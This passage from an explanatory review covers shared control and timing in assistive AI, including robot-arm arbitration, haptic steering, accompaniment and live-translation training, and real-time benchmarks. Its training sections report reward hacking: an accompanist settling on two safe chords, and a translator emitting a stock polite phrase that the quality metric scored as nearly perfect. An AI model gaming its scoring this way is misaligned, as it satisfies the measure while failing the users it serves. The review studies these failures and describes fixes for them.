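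Eighteen people tried the system on three tasks. It took less effort to use than steering the arm unaided, and it matched a version that was given the locations of all the objects. When that version's list of goals was incomplete or wrong, users became frustrated and performed worse. A machine that strongly favors the wrong goal will steer against the person when they most need control.

Knowing the right goal isn't enough either, if the machine is clumsy. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, therefore multiplied confidence in the goal by confidence in the machine's own competence. To estimate competence, the program generates four extra plans for the same movement. If they scatter widely or move jerkily, it lowers the score. The weight is:

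*α* = *σ*(5 × (goal confidence × competence − 0.4) − disagreement)

Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Disagreement is 0 when the two commands point the same way and 1 when they are opposite. If the machine is 90 per cent confident about the goal, the formula gives these weights:

| Competence | Machine's weight when the commands agree | Machine's weight when they are opposite |
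|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Left out of the formula | 0.92 | 0.82 |

When the machine's competence is low, most of the control shifts to the person. Open disagreement shifts much less, and a machine with high confidence keeps three quarters of the control even while the person opposes it.

Twelve people used four versions to move and stack small blocks, half the time with objects the machine hadn't trained on. Each version had 48 trials. People succeeded in 83 per cent without help and 92 per cent with the full formula, a difference of about four trials. Everyone did the unaided version first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

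Success fell to 44 per cent with the formula based only on the goal, and to 10 per cent with a fixed half-and-half mix. Practice can't explain these drops, because it should have made these versions look better. Most people could do the task alone, but the help stopped them, which Du and colleagues call over-helping.

Their measure of competence can also be misleading, because four plans that agree closely will score well even if all four are wrong. A language model can be confidently mistaken in the same way. In a car, a system that mistakes a shadow for a wall may produce the same plan every time.

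### Forces the driver can overpower

In a third arrangement, the driver and the machine both turn the same steering wheel. A motor turns the wheel towards the machine's planned path, and the driver feels this and can go along with it or resist. If the motor applies 3 newton-metres to the right and the driver 4 to the left, the wheel goes left. The arithmetic resembles blending, but the driver feels a disagreement through the hands instead of having to work it out from what the car does. The designer can also keep the motor weak enough for the driver to overpower it. UN Regulation 79, on steering, limits the effort needed to override such a system to 50 newtons, about the force needed to lift 5 kilograms.

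In *Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) tested the idea with 11 people in a driving simulator. Help from the wheel improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced people's need to look at the road by 29 per cent. Needing to look at the road less is welcome for a driver checking a mirror, but worrying if the driver uses the spare attention to read messages.

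The wheel doesn't have to apply force all the time. In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (2015), Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter tested 32 drivers with wheels that guided them continuously and wheels that guided them only when the car was more than half a metre off course. Both kinds prevented large errors, but drivers kept closer to the middle of the lane with continuous guidance and were more satisfied with it.

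Continuous guidance had two disadvantages. Drivers applied more variable force, a sign that they were sometimes fighting the wheel. And when the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, drivers who had been using it steered worse for a short time. Drivers who had received help only near the edge did not, presumably because they had been doing the steering themselves.

Which of the three arrangements is best depends on the situation. A gentle force on the wheel may do nothing for a driver who hasn't noticed the van, and half-strength braking would still end in a crash. Full braking is the right choice in that case, and the driver can still steer because the machine controls only the brakes. For keeping in lane, where errors are small and easy to correct, a force that the driver can overpower does less harm when the machine is wrong. Blending by software suits a robot arm that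 moves a few centimetres a second, because the software has time to detect that the person objects, but a driver at 100 km/h may not have time to work out why the car is turning less sharply than they are steering.

### When drivers trust the car too much

All these arrangements rely on the driver to overrule the machine when it is wrong, or to act when it does nothing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers would do so. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that steered and braked for itself very reliably for about half an hour, then failed to respond to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag.

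The researchers had told participants about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and some received reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 participants still hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Some had apparently expected the car to deal with it, and by the time they realised it wouldn't, they had too little room left.

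Gaze is a poor guide to when the car should intervene. A driver looking at a van ahead may be about to steer round it or may be waiting for the car to brake, and the two look much the same on camera. A car that treated open eyes as a sign that the driver was in control would hold back in both cases. Drivers would be more likely to wait for the car to brake if it had done so dependably on earlier trips.

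## Training an assistant to anticipate and adapt

An assistant that acts on partial input has to learn what to expect of people. Engineers usually start by training it to imitate recordings, such as finished songs or translated speeches.

### Why imitation is not enough

To train an accompanist by imitation, engineers give a model the melody and chords of a real song up to some point, then adjust the model to make the song's next chord more probable. During training, the earlier chords are always good because they come from the song, but in live performance they are the model's own, and some are wrong. The model was never trained to continue from a wrong chord, so one mistake may lead to another. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*.

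Slow recovery can do more harm than frequent mistakes. Suppose a model that is playing well has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong on each beat, and once wrong has a 50 per cent chance of recovering on each beat. In the long run it will be wrong on about 9 per cent of beats (0.05/0.55). If its chance of recovering is only 5 per cent, it will be wrong on half of them, even though its chance of going wrong hasn't changed.

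Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, found this problem in a model trained on 38,000 popular songs. Given the right chords for the first eight beats, it then played about as well as their more elaborate models. When it had to start by itself, its first chords were usually wrong, and its harmony never came close to that level. It had learned which chords go together, but after a bad start it continued its own chord sequence without following the melody.

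### How ReaLchords learns from its own playing

ReaLchords, which supplies the chords in ReaLJam, starts from this imitation model. It divides time into sixteenth notes and chooses each chord based only on the earlier melody and chords, not on the melody note played at the same time.

The model then improves through *reinforcement learning*, in which it makes its own attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Each round has four steps:

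1. The model plays chords to a whole melody from the collection, choosing each chord from the past alone.
2. Reward models, which have the complete melody and chords, score the result.
3. A teacher model, which also has the complete melody, estimates how probable each of the possible chords should have been.
4. Training adjusts the accompanist towards higher scores and towards the teacher's choices.

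Because the model builds on its own chords in the first step, it meets its own mistakes and can learn what to do after them. Training maximises the average, over many melodies, of:

*R*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × *D*(*π* ‖ *φ*)

Here *x* is the melody, *y* is the chords the model played, and *R* is the reward. *D* measures how far the model's chord probabilities, *π*, are from the teacher's, *φ*, and *β* sets the weight of that difference. Wu and colleagues set *β* to 0.5 and multiplied the reward models' scores by 50.

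*D* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each possible chord, it multiplies the model's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the teacher's, then adds up the results. If the model gives a chord a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that chord adds 0.5 × ln 50, or 1.96. If the teacher gives it 0.4, it adds only 0.11. The model is therefore penalised most for giving high probabilities to chords that have very low probabilities under the teacher.

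For example, the teacher's input may show that the melody is about to leave the key, so the teacher gives a low probability to chords that would clash. The accompanist doesn't have that information, but it can learn which melodic patterns usually come before such a change.

The reward comes from two kinds of model that don't need human ratings. Both learn from real songs and from melodies paired with chords from a different song. One encodes the melody and chords separately and scores how well they match, which makes it sensitive to harmony. The other processes them together and estimates the probability that they belong to the same song, which is meant to improve timing. A second version, ReaLchords-M, also scores shorter fragments, so that a brief mistake doesn't lower the score for everything around it.

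Fixed rules subtract points for holding a chord longer than eight beats, staying silent too much or stopping before the melody ends. Without these rules, ReaLchords was silent for 28 per cent of the time the melody was playing, compared with 5 per cent when they applied.

Wu and colleagues measured harmony by how much of the time the melody's note was one of the notes in the chord.

| How the model learned | Melody note in the chord |
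|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.0% |
| Teacher, continuing from the real songs' chords | 35.3% |
| Teacher, continuing from the model's own chords | 46.5% |
| Reward models, without the future-seeing teacher | 46.1% |
| ReaLchords (both) | 48.2% |
| ReaLchords-M (both, with scores for fragments) | 54.3% |
| The teacher itself, with the whole melody | 63.7% |
| Real songs | 70.9% |

The second and third rows are the most direct evidence of exposure bias. Both used the same teacher, but it helped only when the model trained on its own chords. The teacher and the reward models improved results by about the same amount, and combining them added only about two points.

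The evidence on timing is weaker. Wu and colleagues compared the timing of chords against notes in each model's output with that in real songs. The imitation model scored 14.2, ReaLchords 16.1 and ReaLchords-M 17.2 (lower is better). The scores varied a lot between training runs, so timing may not have worsened, but the scores don't show that it improved.

### A listening test and a sudden change of key

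Ten musicians compared pairs of eight-second clips and chose the more musical one, giving 192 ratings in all. They preferred the model that had learned only from the teacher to the imitation model, and they preferred both versions of ReaLchords to those two models. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

For a harder test, Wu and colleagues moved the melody up six semitones at the 17th beat. A song in C major would jump to F sharp major, which shares only two of its seven notes. The imitation model's harmony got worse and never recovered, while the harmony from both versions of ReaLchords soon returned to its earlier level. In one example, both the imitation model and ReaLchords played a wrong chord after the change. ReaLchords then found the new key, but the imitation model carried on as before.

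ReaLchords also learned to wait, often staying silent for the first few beats, as human players do with an unfamiliar partner. Wu and colleagues think this came from a trade-off between the penalty for silence and the low reward for a bad guess. The designers had exempted the first two beats from the penalty, but they hadn't told the model to wait. So a system can learn some deference without a rule requiring it, if wrong guesses lose more points than silence.

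### When safe chords score best

Eight-second clips are too short to reveal whether an accompanist becomes boring. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that ReaLchords varied the length of its chords less than the imitation model did, and suspected that it was choosing "safer" progressions. The follow-up paper, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025), treats this as *reward hacking*, raising the score in a way the designers didn't want.

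A few simple chords can fit most of a melody. The C and G chords, for example, together contain five of the seven notes of the C major scale. An accompanist that alternates between them needs to predict very little and will seldom clash badly with a tune in that key. One musician who played with ReaLchords complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training* adds another network, the *discriminator*, which learns to tell the accompanist's chord sequences from those in real songs. The accompanist receives an additional reward of −ln(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the chords come from a real song. The reward is about 0.1 when *d* is 0.1 and about 2.3 when *d* is 0.9. Two chords repeated for a minute are easy to identify as artificial, so they receive little reward. The discriminator doesn't receive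 the melody, so the accompanist still needs the original rewards to make its chords fit.

The two networks have to improve at a similar pace. If the discriminator becomes too good, it rejects everything, so the accompanist gets no useful information about which attempts were better. Therefore, for the first 200 rounds, the discriminator learns once for every five updates to the accompanist. After that, it learns only when the accompanist's average extra reward over the last three updates is above 1, which corresponds to a discriminator estimate of about 0.63.

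The next table gives the same harmony measure as before and a diversity score that estimates how many distinct chord patterns a model uses. Diversity scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Harmony, recorded melodies | Diversity, recorded melodies | Harmony, live musicians | Diversity, live musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36.8% | 29.5 | 44.8% | 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 48.4% | 21.0 | 46.2% | 9.8 |
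| New method without the discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| New method with the discriminator | 49.7% | 26.6 | 46.7% | 11.8 |
| Chords in the real songs | 72.7% | 27.9 | – | – |

On recorded melodies, the discriminator brought diversity most of the way back to the level of real songs and slightly improved harmony. The rewards still have to be balanced. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward cut harmony from 49.7 to 45.6 per cent, and without the fixed rules the model produced sequences that weren't valid chords.

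Twelve experienced musicians then played with the imitation model, ReaLchords and the new model, without knowing which was which. With each one they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. On average, they rated the new model highest for how well its chords matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control.

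The live harmony scores of the two models were almost the same, so the higher ratings probably came more from variety than from better-fitting chords. An accompanist that repeats two chords may seem unresponsive, even if both chords fit. The discriminator may not explain all of the improvement, though, because the new model had also trained on two more song collections than ReaLchords and with a separate reward for varied choices. The musicians didn't try the version without the discriminator.

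All three models ran in a version of ReaLJam that committed to its chords four beats ahead. The tempo was 80 beats a minute, so for three seconds after a key change, the musicians would still hear chords chosen before it.

### Teaching a translator when to speak

Live translators can also guess too early, and researchers have trained them with a future-seeing teacher too. *DIAL-S2ST* (Choi, Ahn and Chung, 2026) starts with Hibiki, which translates French speech into English speech. The teacher is Hibiki with up to two extra seconds of the speaker's words, and the student is Hibiki without them. The student produces a translation, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. Since the teacher can often translate a word while the student would still wait, the student learns to speak sooner.

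Some of the teacher's choices depend on words that the student cannot predict. A student that copied these choices would learn to make overconfident guesses. Choi and colleagues therefore ignore the largest disagreements, such as when the teacher is certain of a word that the student gives less than about a 1 in 22,000 chance. This raised the BLEU score from 33.1 to 34.4 at a lag of about 2.2 seconds.

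The student again did better when it practised on its own output rather than on the teacher's translations, especially at short lags. It scored 32.5 rather than 31.1 at a lag of 1.8 seconds, and 35.6 rather than 35.5 at 2.8 seconds. The method needed only ten hours of French speech, and users can adjust the lag of the finished model.

Learning from such a teacher can also make a model too quiet. Choi and colleagues normally measure the disagreement from the teacher's side, which penalises the student for missing words the teacher predicts. When they measured it from the student's side, as ReaLchords does, the translator stopped speaking altogether. An accompanist that learned from its teacher without the fixed rules was silent a third of the time. Training probably favours silence because it seldom contradicts the teacher's predictions outright.

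*Stable-prefix training* instead uses complete sentences to decide which early words were safe. Hoang, Axelrod and Post (2026), in *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation*, had a language model translate each sentence in full, and then translate its first word, its first two words, and so on. They kept only the opening words that matched the full translation. For "Does he playfully tease you?", the full German translation is *Neckt er dich spielerisch?*

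| English so far | Early translation | Part kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| Does | *Macht* | Nothing |
| Does he | *Tut er das* | Nothing |
| Does he playfully | *Tut er das spielerisch* | Nothing |
| Does he playfully tease | *Neckt er* | *Neckt er* |
| Does he playfully tease you? | *Neckt er dich spielerisch?* | The whole sentence |

The method keeps words that an earlier attempt got right, even if a later attempt produces different ones. The model learns from these examples to write nothing until it reaches "tease", and then to write two words. When translating live, it compares the probability of its best next word with the probability of stopping, and writes the word if the difference is above a threshold.

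Hoang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to translate from English into German, Japanese and Chinese. The trained model waited longer before translating, with its average lag into German rising from 0.8 to 2.2 words, so some of its improvement in quality came from having more of the input. But when the trained and original models used the same kind of threshold, the trained model also had a better overall trade-off between quality and lag in all nine combinations of language and test set.

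The training also made the model's confidence more accurate on partial input, where the models that guessed cities from clues were weak. The error in its estimates of whether to write or stop fell by 31 to 46 per cent, and by 48 to 55 per cent when the model had at most 30 per cent of the sentence. Training only on complete sentences gave almost no improvement, which supports the earlier suspicion that calibration on complete input doesn't carry over to partial input.

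However, the method treats an early translation as safe only if it matches one particular full translation. A human interpreter might open with different words that leave several good ways to continue. Stable-prefix training would discard that opening, so it teaches the model more about waiting than about flexible phrasing.

### Rewarding speed without rewarding haste

Reinforcement learning can reward both quality and speed, but speed is much easier to improve, because a translator can always say something sooner. In *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore reward speed only in sentences that are good enough. They measure quality with MetricX, a learned score from −25 to 0. If a sentence scores below −5, they count its delay as ten seconds, however quickly it arrived.

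The model produces 16 translations of each stretch of speech, and training compares each one's quality and delay with the group's average. The reward is the resulting quality score minus half the resulting delay score. Suppose one translation arrives after one second and scores −8 for quality, and another arrives after two seconds and scores −3. The first counts as ten seconds late, so the second scores better on both speed and quality.

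| Training | Lag | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.2 s | 0.735 | 44.5 |
| Quality and speed rewarded separately | 1.6 s | 0.798 | 41.1 |
| Speed rewarded if the whole passage is good enough | 1.5 s | 0.816 | 42.8 |
| Speed rewarded if the sentence is good enough | 1.4 s | 0.823 | 43.4 |

The threshold worked better when applied to single sentences than to whole passages, probably because a passage can have a good average score even if one sentence is bad. Raising the threshold to −3 made the model much slower, since fewer sentences qualified for the speed reward. Lowering it to −7 or −9 made the model faster but less accurate.

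All the trained versions had lower BLEU scores than the imitation model. BLEU can penalise a good translation for using different words, but Ouyang and colleagues also had Gemini judge the results, and its scores added to their concern that the model was partly exploiting the quality measure. They found that training slightly increased the risk of omissions too.

An earlier version of the model clearly exploited the measure. When the speaker said "There is a technique element too", the model wrote the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX gave this −0.53, almost a perfect score. The tool that matched translations to source sentences always found a match, even for nonsense, and MetricX missed the error. The polite phrase, like the two repeated chords, fits almost anywhere. Ouyang and colleagues switched to a matching tool that can report that a sentence has no translation, and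 gave such sentences the worst possible score.

In *Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data*, Labiausse, Fabre and colleagues (2026) trained Hibiki-Zero without a separate reward for speed. They first used translations matched sentence by sentence to the original speech, which are easier to obtain than translations matched word by word. They delayed the start of each translated sentence by a random amount, up to half the length of the original sentence. The model learned to translate, but with a long lag.

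Reinforcement learning then shortened the lag. At regular points in the speech, the system compares the translation so far with a reference translation of every sentence the speaker has started, including the one in progress. A slow translator scores badly because words are missing. Wrong guesses also lower the score, and they continue to lower it at later points because the translator can't delete them. The reward combines these scores with a BLEU score for the finished translation.

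Labiausse and colleagues report better translation quality and shorter delays than earlier systems when translating into English. They chose a single measure partly because Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, an earlier translator, had many interacting rewards that led to unstable training and reward hacking. *SimPOTrans* (2026) also avoids an explicit reward for speed. *CRESiST* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a speed reward based on how many words the model is likely to write before it listens again, and balances it against how well the model predicts the correct translation.

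### Practising on a simulated clock

An agent that calls tools while a person is talking needs training examples in which words and results arrive at realistic times, but ordinary training data contains the complete request from the start. Hooper and colleagues therefore built a simulated clock that counts time in tokens, the pieces of text a model writes. If a model writes 150 tokens a second, a flight search that takes 0.6 seconds returns its result after 90 tokens, and a two-second pause before the caller's next words lasts 300 tokens.

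The model can write until the next event is due. The clock then interrupts it and inserts the new words or results. If the model pauses, the clock jumps to the next event.

Hooper and colleagues decided when each tool call should happen by giving a larger model the request piece by piece and asking which calls it could already make. They looked for the earliest point at which the model got the call and all its details right. The model then wrote the reasoning that would lead to each call.

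In 10 per cent of the examples, the agent makes a wrong call early on and later changes or removes it. These are real mistakes that the larger model made when it had only part of the request. A small model trained on such examples can learn that "no, make that Boston" means it should replace the search for New York. When an interruption cuts off the model's writing, training ignores the last token so the model doesn't learn to stop there by itself.

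Qwen2.5-3B completed 62.1 per cent of the laptop-assistant tasks when trained with the clock. With ordinary training on complete requests, it completed only 14.3 per cent when the words arrived gradually. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 65.2 and 10.8 per cent.

But the agents were still imitating examples, and another model had made the mistakes in those examples. Exposure bias may partly explain why the agents did so badly on natural, hesitant speech, although Hooper and colleagues didn't test this. A next step would be to let the agents make their own early calls on the simulated clock and reward them for recovering from mistakes, as ReaLchords does with chords.

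### What the objectives leave out

A model is unlikely to develop a quality that neither its training examples nor its rewards encourage. *NaturalFlow* (2026) gives an example from translation. Hibiki learned to speak as soon as it had enough context for the next words, so it talks in bursts separated by long silences and is tiring to listen to. *NaturalFlow* addresses this by adding training that favours smoother speech.

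None of the objectives described here rewards leaving a choice to the person. Wu and colleagues asked the 12 musicians in their study how much control they felt they had. The model had never been trained to give them control, and the higher ratings were a side effect of more varied chords.

SpeakRL (Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), which Hooper and colleagues mention, uses reinforcement learning to train agents in a related behaviour, asking for clarification. Asking gives the person a say, but an agent can ask about a detail and still decide the main question itself. For example, it might ask whether a caller wants a window seat on a flight the caller hasn't decided to take.

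A designer could also train an assistant with a penalty for settling things too soon, which Jo and colleagues already count as part of the loss. This would need different training data, because in the training described here the melody, speech or request is fixed in advance and the assistant cannot change it. That matters little for translation, since speakers seldom adjust to their interpreter. But for a voice agent, the data leaves out cases where the agent influences the request, such as when an undecided caller accepts Thursday because the agent suggested it.

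Training with a partner who reacts would include such cases, but it could also reward the assistant for taking over. Wu and colleagues built a simulated melody player that adapts to the chords, though they used it only for testing. With this partner, the imitation model's harmony score rose from 36.8 to 65.0 per cent, slightly higher than the new model's 64.8. The score rose because the partner had learned to fit in with the chords, not because the imitation model had become any better at following a melody.

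A harmony score can't distinguish an accompanist that follows the pianist from one that the pianist has to follow. A designer could test for this by having the simulated pianist play once with the accompanist and once without it, then measuring how much the chords changed the melody. A large change wouldn't always be a fault, because a good accompanist sometimes gives a pianist a better idea.

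## Measuring whether an assistant acts at the right time

Designers need a way to score timing, both to train a system and to choose between finished ones. A system can usually trade quality for speed, so a score for either is not very informative without the other.

### Why speed and quality belong on one plot

In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026) tested three systems that translate German speech into English speech. They measured quality with xCOMET, a learned metric, which they report out of 100. In the table below, the last two columns subtract an invented penalty for each second of delay.

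| System | Delay | Quality | Quality minus 2 points per second | Quality minus 5 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 5.9 s | 88.6 | 76.8 | 59.0 |
| Hibiki-Zero | 3.3 s | 79.5 | 72.9 | 62.9 |
| SeamlessStreaming | 3.8 s | 79.0 | 71.3 | 59.8 |

Seed LiveInterpret ranks first when each second of delay deducts 2 points from the score, but last when it deducts 5. It scores 9.1 points higher than Hibiki-Zero before the deduction but takes 2.6 seconds longer, so Hibiki-Zero overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 3.5 points per second.

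A plot of quality against delay would show that SeamlessStreaming is both slower and less accurate than Hibiki-Zero, so it can't be the best choice, however much weight delay is given. The plot leaves open the choice between the other two systems, which depends on the listener. A combined score ranks them using a fixed weight for delay, and someone who reads only the score may not know what that weight was.

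Some evidence suggests that listeners mind delay less than engineers do. In *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026) report that their 2025 entry was much faster than the winner but translated less well, and that human judges clearly preferred the slower system. So for 2026 they chose a policy that waits longer.

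### Scoring a voice agent's timing

*Full-Duplex-Bench*, a test for models that can listen while they speak, plays recorded speech to a model and logs when it talks. Version 1 covers four situations: the user pauses, finishes a turn, interrupts, or leaves room for an "mm-hm". A model should start talking after nearly every finished turn and during almost no pauses. Neither rate is enough alone, because a model that talked all the time would respond to every finished turn but also talk through every pause.

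Version 1.5 records whether the model stops or carries on when somebody speaks over it, and how quickly. The user may interrupt, say "mm-hm" or talk to another person, or there may be a voice in the background. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that both versions are heavily scripted and involve no tools. The tests can measure how quickly a model replies, but not whether it completes a task such as moving a caller's appointment.

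EVA-Bench, their own test, runs whole calls between an agent and a simulated caller. It scores each reply by when it starts, with the score rising and falling in straight lines between these points:

| Start of the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s or more before the caller finishes | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 s after the caller finishes | 1 |
| 3.5 s or more after the caller finishes | 0 |

A reply after 0.2 seconds, the usual gap in human conversation, scores 0.7, while a reply after 2 seconds scores 1. A call passes on timing if its turns average at least 0.8, so an agent that always replied as quickly as people do would fail on timing.

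Bogavelli and colleagues chose the upper limit to suit current agents. The fastest took about a second to reply and most pipelines took 2 to 5, so a limit based on human conversation would have penalised most turns and made the systems hard to tell apart. Their limit is sensible for ranking today's agents, but a full score doesn't mean that callers are happy with the wait. An agent that uses other software can take 3 seconds without penalty, and its score reaches zero only at 5, even though the caller hears the same silence whether or not the agent is using other software.

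The scoring also determines how acting too early compares with acting too late. If the agent interrupts the caller, that turn can score at most 0.5, however brief the interruption. A reply that starts 2.75 seconds after the caller finishes also scores 0.5. A caller who often pauses to find a word might consider the interruption much worse, while a caller in a hurry might prefer being interrupted to waiting.

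Results for 12 systems show why a single overall score would be misleading. A pipeline built on GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate for accuracy, at 50 per cent of calls, but passed on experience, which includes timing, in only 0.7 per cent. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed on accuracy in 47 per cent of calls and on experience in 57 per cent.

An average delay can also leave out the worst failures, because a turn with no reply has no delay to measure. In five of the seven pipelines, more than half of the calls that ended in silence did so after the caller said fewer than five words, such as "Yes, that's correct." EVA-Bench counts these failures against the agent's timing.

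### Why measures of translation delay disagree

Translation researchers have several formulas for measuring delay, including average lagging. *Better Late Than Never* (Polák, Papi and colleagues, 2025) found that five standard measures ranked the systems in the 2023 IWSLT contest in substantially different orders. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to how researchers cut recordings into sentences before testing.

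When a sentence clip ends, the testing program requests the rest of the translation, and the system delivers it immediately. In a continuous talk, the system would first have to detect that the sentence had ended, which takes about half a second in one example. Some measures include all the words that arrive after the clip ends, and others include only the first.

If a system translates nothing until a three-second clip is over, average lagging gives it a delay of three seconds, which looks like that of a good interpreter. In a continuous talk, the same system might never start. Polák and colleagues found many systems that produced most of their translation after the input had ended. Removing them from one set of English-to-German tests cut the number of systems from 68 to 46.

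Average lagging also rewarded systems for padding their translations. Until researchers adjusted the formula for length, a translation much longer than the reference could receive a negative delay. Polák and colleagues propose a new measure that counts only the words a system produces before the clip ends. A second version, for continuous recordings, leaves out only the words produced after the whole recording ends.

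Even on continuous speech, the average delay can stay low while a backlog grows. Xue and colleagues tested two systems on English talks of about ten minutes. Japanese translations usually took longer to say than the English, so the delay built up until sentences were ending more than 200 seconds late, but the systems' average delays into Japanese were only 2.4 and 9.4 seconds. Those averages leave out translated words spoken after the talk ends, when the backlog is greatest, which may explain part of the difference. Designers should therefore report the delay near the end of a long talk as well as the average.

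### What professionals mean by prompt

All these formulas assume that promptness can be measured by time. Zhang and Nakamura (2026), in *Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals*, tested this assumption with 622 segments by seven human interpreters working between Chinese and English. Two senior interpreters rated how well each segment kept pace with the speaker, from 0 to 3, without being told the measured delay. Zhang and Nakamura then tried to predict the average rating for speeches their model hadn't trained on.

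| Information used | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Delay before the interpreter started | 0.32 |
| Delay and predicted quality | 0.48 |
| Delay and simple features of the text, such as length and punctuation | 0.63 |
| All of these | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and 0.63 for about 40 per cent. One reason for the difference may be that an interpreter who starts quickly but leaves out half the message hasn't kept up. Unlike the starting time, the length of the output gives some indication of such omissions.

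The raters may also have let a good general impression affect every score. They rated quality and promptness in the same session, and could read transcripts and replay the audio. One rater's quality scores, together with the delay, predicted that rater's own promptness scores with a correlation of 0.91, but the other rater's with a correlation of only 0.43.

The two raters also agreed only weakly on promptness, with a correlation of 0.26. Measured delay correlated somewhat with one rater's scores (0.40) and very little with the other's (0.11). These results are good reason not to substitute measured delay for these professionals' judgement. The study can't establish what promptness means to an audience that follows the speech live and can't replay it.

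### Separating slow servers from poor decisions

An assistant may act late because the model spent too long thinking, or because the servers running it were slow. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, separate these causes with 50 tasks in which the situation keeps changing. Thirty use simulated websites, for example to win an auction before bidding closes, and 20 are games. The tasks can run on three clocks:

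- On the *wall clock*, the situation changes for as long as the model's reply really takes.
- On the *paused clock*, nothing changes while the model prepares its action.
- On the *token clock*, the situation moves on by one second for every 64 tokens the model writes, however fast its servers are.

They tested 12 models in real time. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44 per cent of tasks in its best run and an average of 43 per cent over three runs. It completed only 36 per cent of tasks all three times, which matters when there may be no second chance, as when buying a ticket.

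Six models also ran on the other two clocks. With low reasoning effort, they completed the following shares of tasks:

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 27% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 13% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 15% |

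Claude Opus 5 loses 18 points when its thinking is timed at the standard token rate, and another 29 when it has to wait for real servers, so faster servers should help it a good deal. Kimi K3 loses 36 points from the token timing alone, so it seems to write too much for the time available. When the researchers allowed it 128 tokens a second, it completed 58 per cent of the tasks.

GPT-Realtime-2 replies quickly but can't do most of the tasks. It does no better when the situation pauses, so speed isn't its main problem. With 50 tasks, each one is worth two points, so small differences between columns may be due to chance.

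More thinking helped all six models on the paused clock, but not always on the others. On the token clock, high effort lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44 to 30 per cent and raised Kimi K3's from 24 to 36 per cent. So the best amount of thinking depends on both the model and the deadline, which is consistent with the stopping rule.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra classify 2,326 failures on the wall clock. It attributed 19 per cent to thinking for too long, 13 per cent to misjudging whether to act or wait, and 9 per cent to missing a change in the situation. Three fast models with no adjustable reasoning almost never thought for too long, but 26 per cent of their failures came from misjudging whether to act or wait. GPT-6 Astra was one of the models tested, so people should check its classifications before anyone relies on the exact shares.

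The choice of deadline also affects whether people or models score higher. Twenty-seven people tried the same tasks and succeeded in 72 per cent of the games, compared with 32 per cent for the best model. On the web tasks, they succeeded only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. People probably needed more time than the deadlines allowed to understand unfamiliar rules.

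### When help arrives after the mistake

Delay also matters when a person does the task and the assistant only advises. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants as they watched simulated people cook, do housework or change phone settings. The assistant could speak up if, for example, the cook was about to plate raw food. The researchers first gave every assistant the same short delay, then ran the cooking and housework tasks again with each assistant's real delay.

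When the kitchen test took delay into account, Gemini 4 Argon's success rate fell from 61 to 33 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 57 to 32. Some of the warnings were correct but arrived after the mistake. Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, rose from 41 to 43 per cent and moved from well below both to first place.

Measuring only success would be misleading here too, because the cook often finished in time even though much of what Muse Glimmer told them was wrong. With real delays, Muse Glimmer's advice scored only 21 out of 100 for quality, while Gemini 4 Argon's scored 58.

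### The value of a half-finished answer

An assistant that stops when the user interrupts may already have said something useful. In *OmniInteract*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this. They played 250 videos to four models in real time and marked 1,430 moments when the assistant should respond, each with a time window for the answer.

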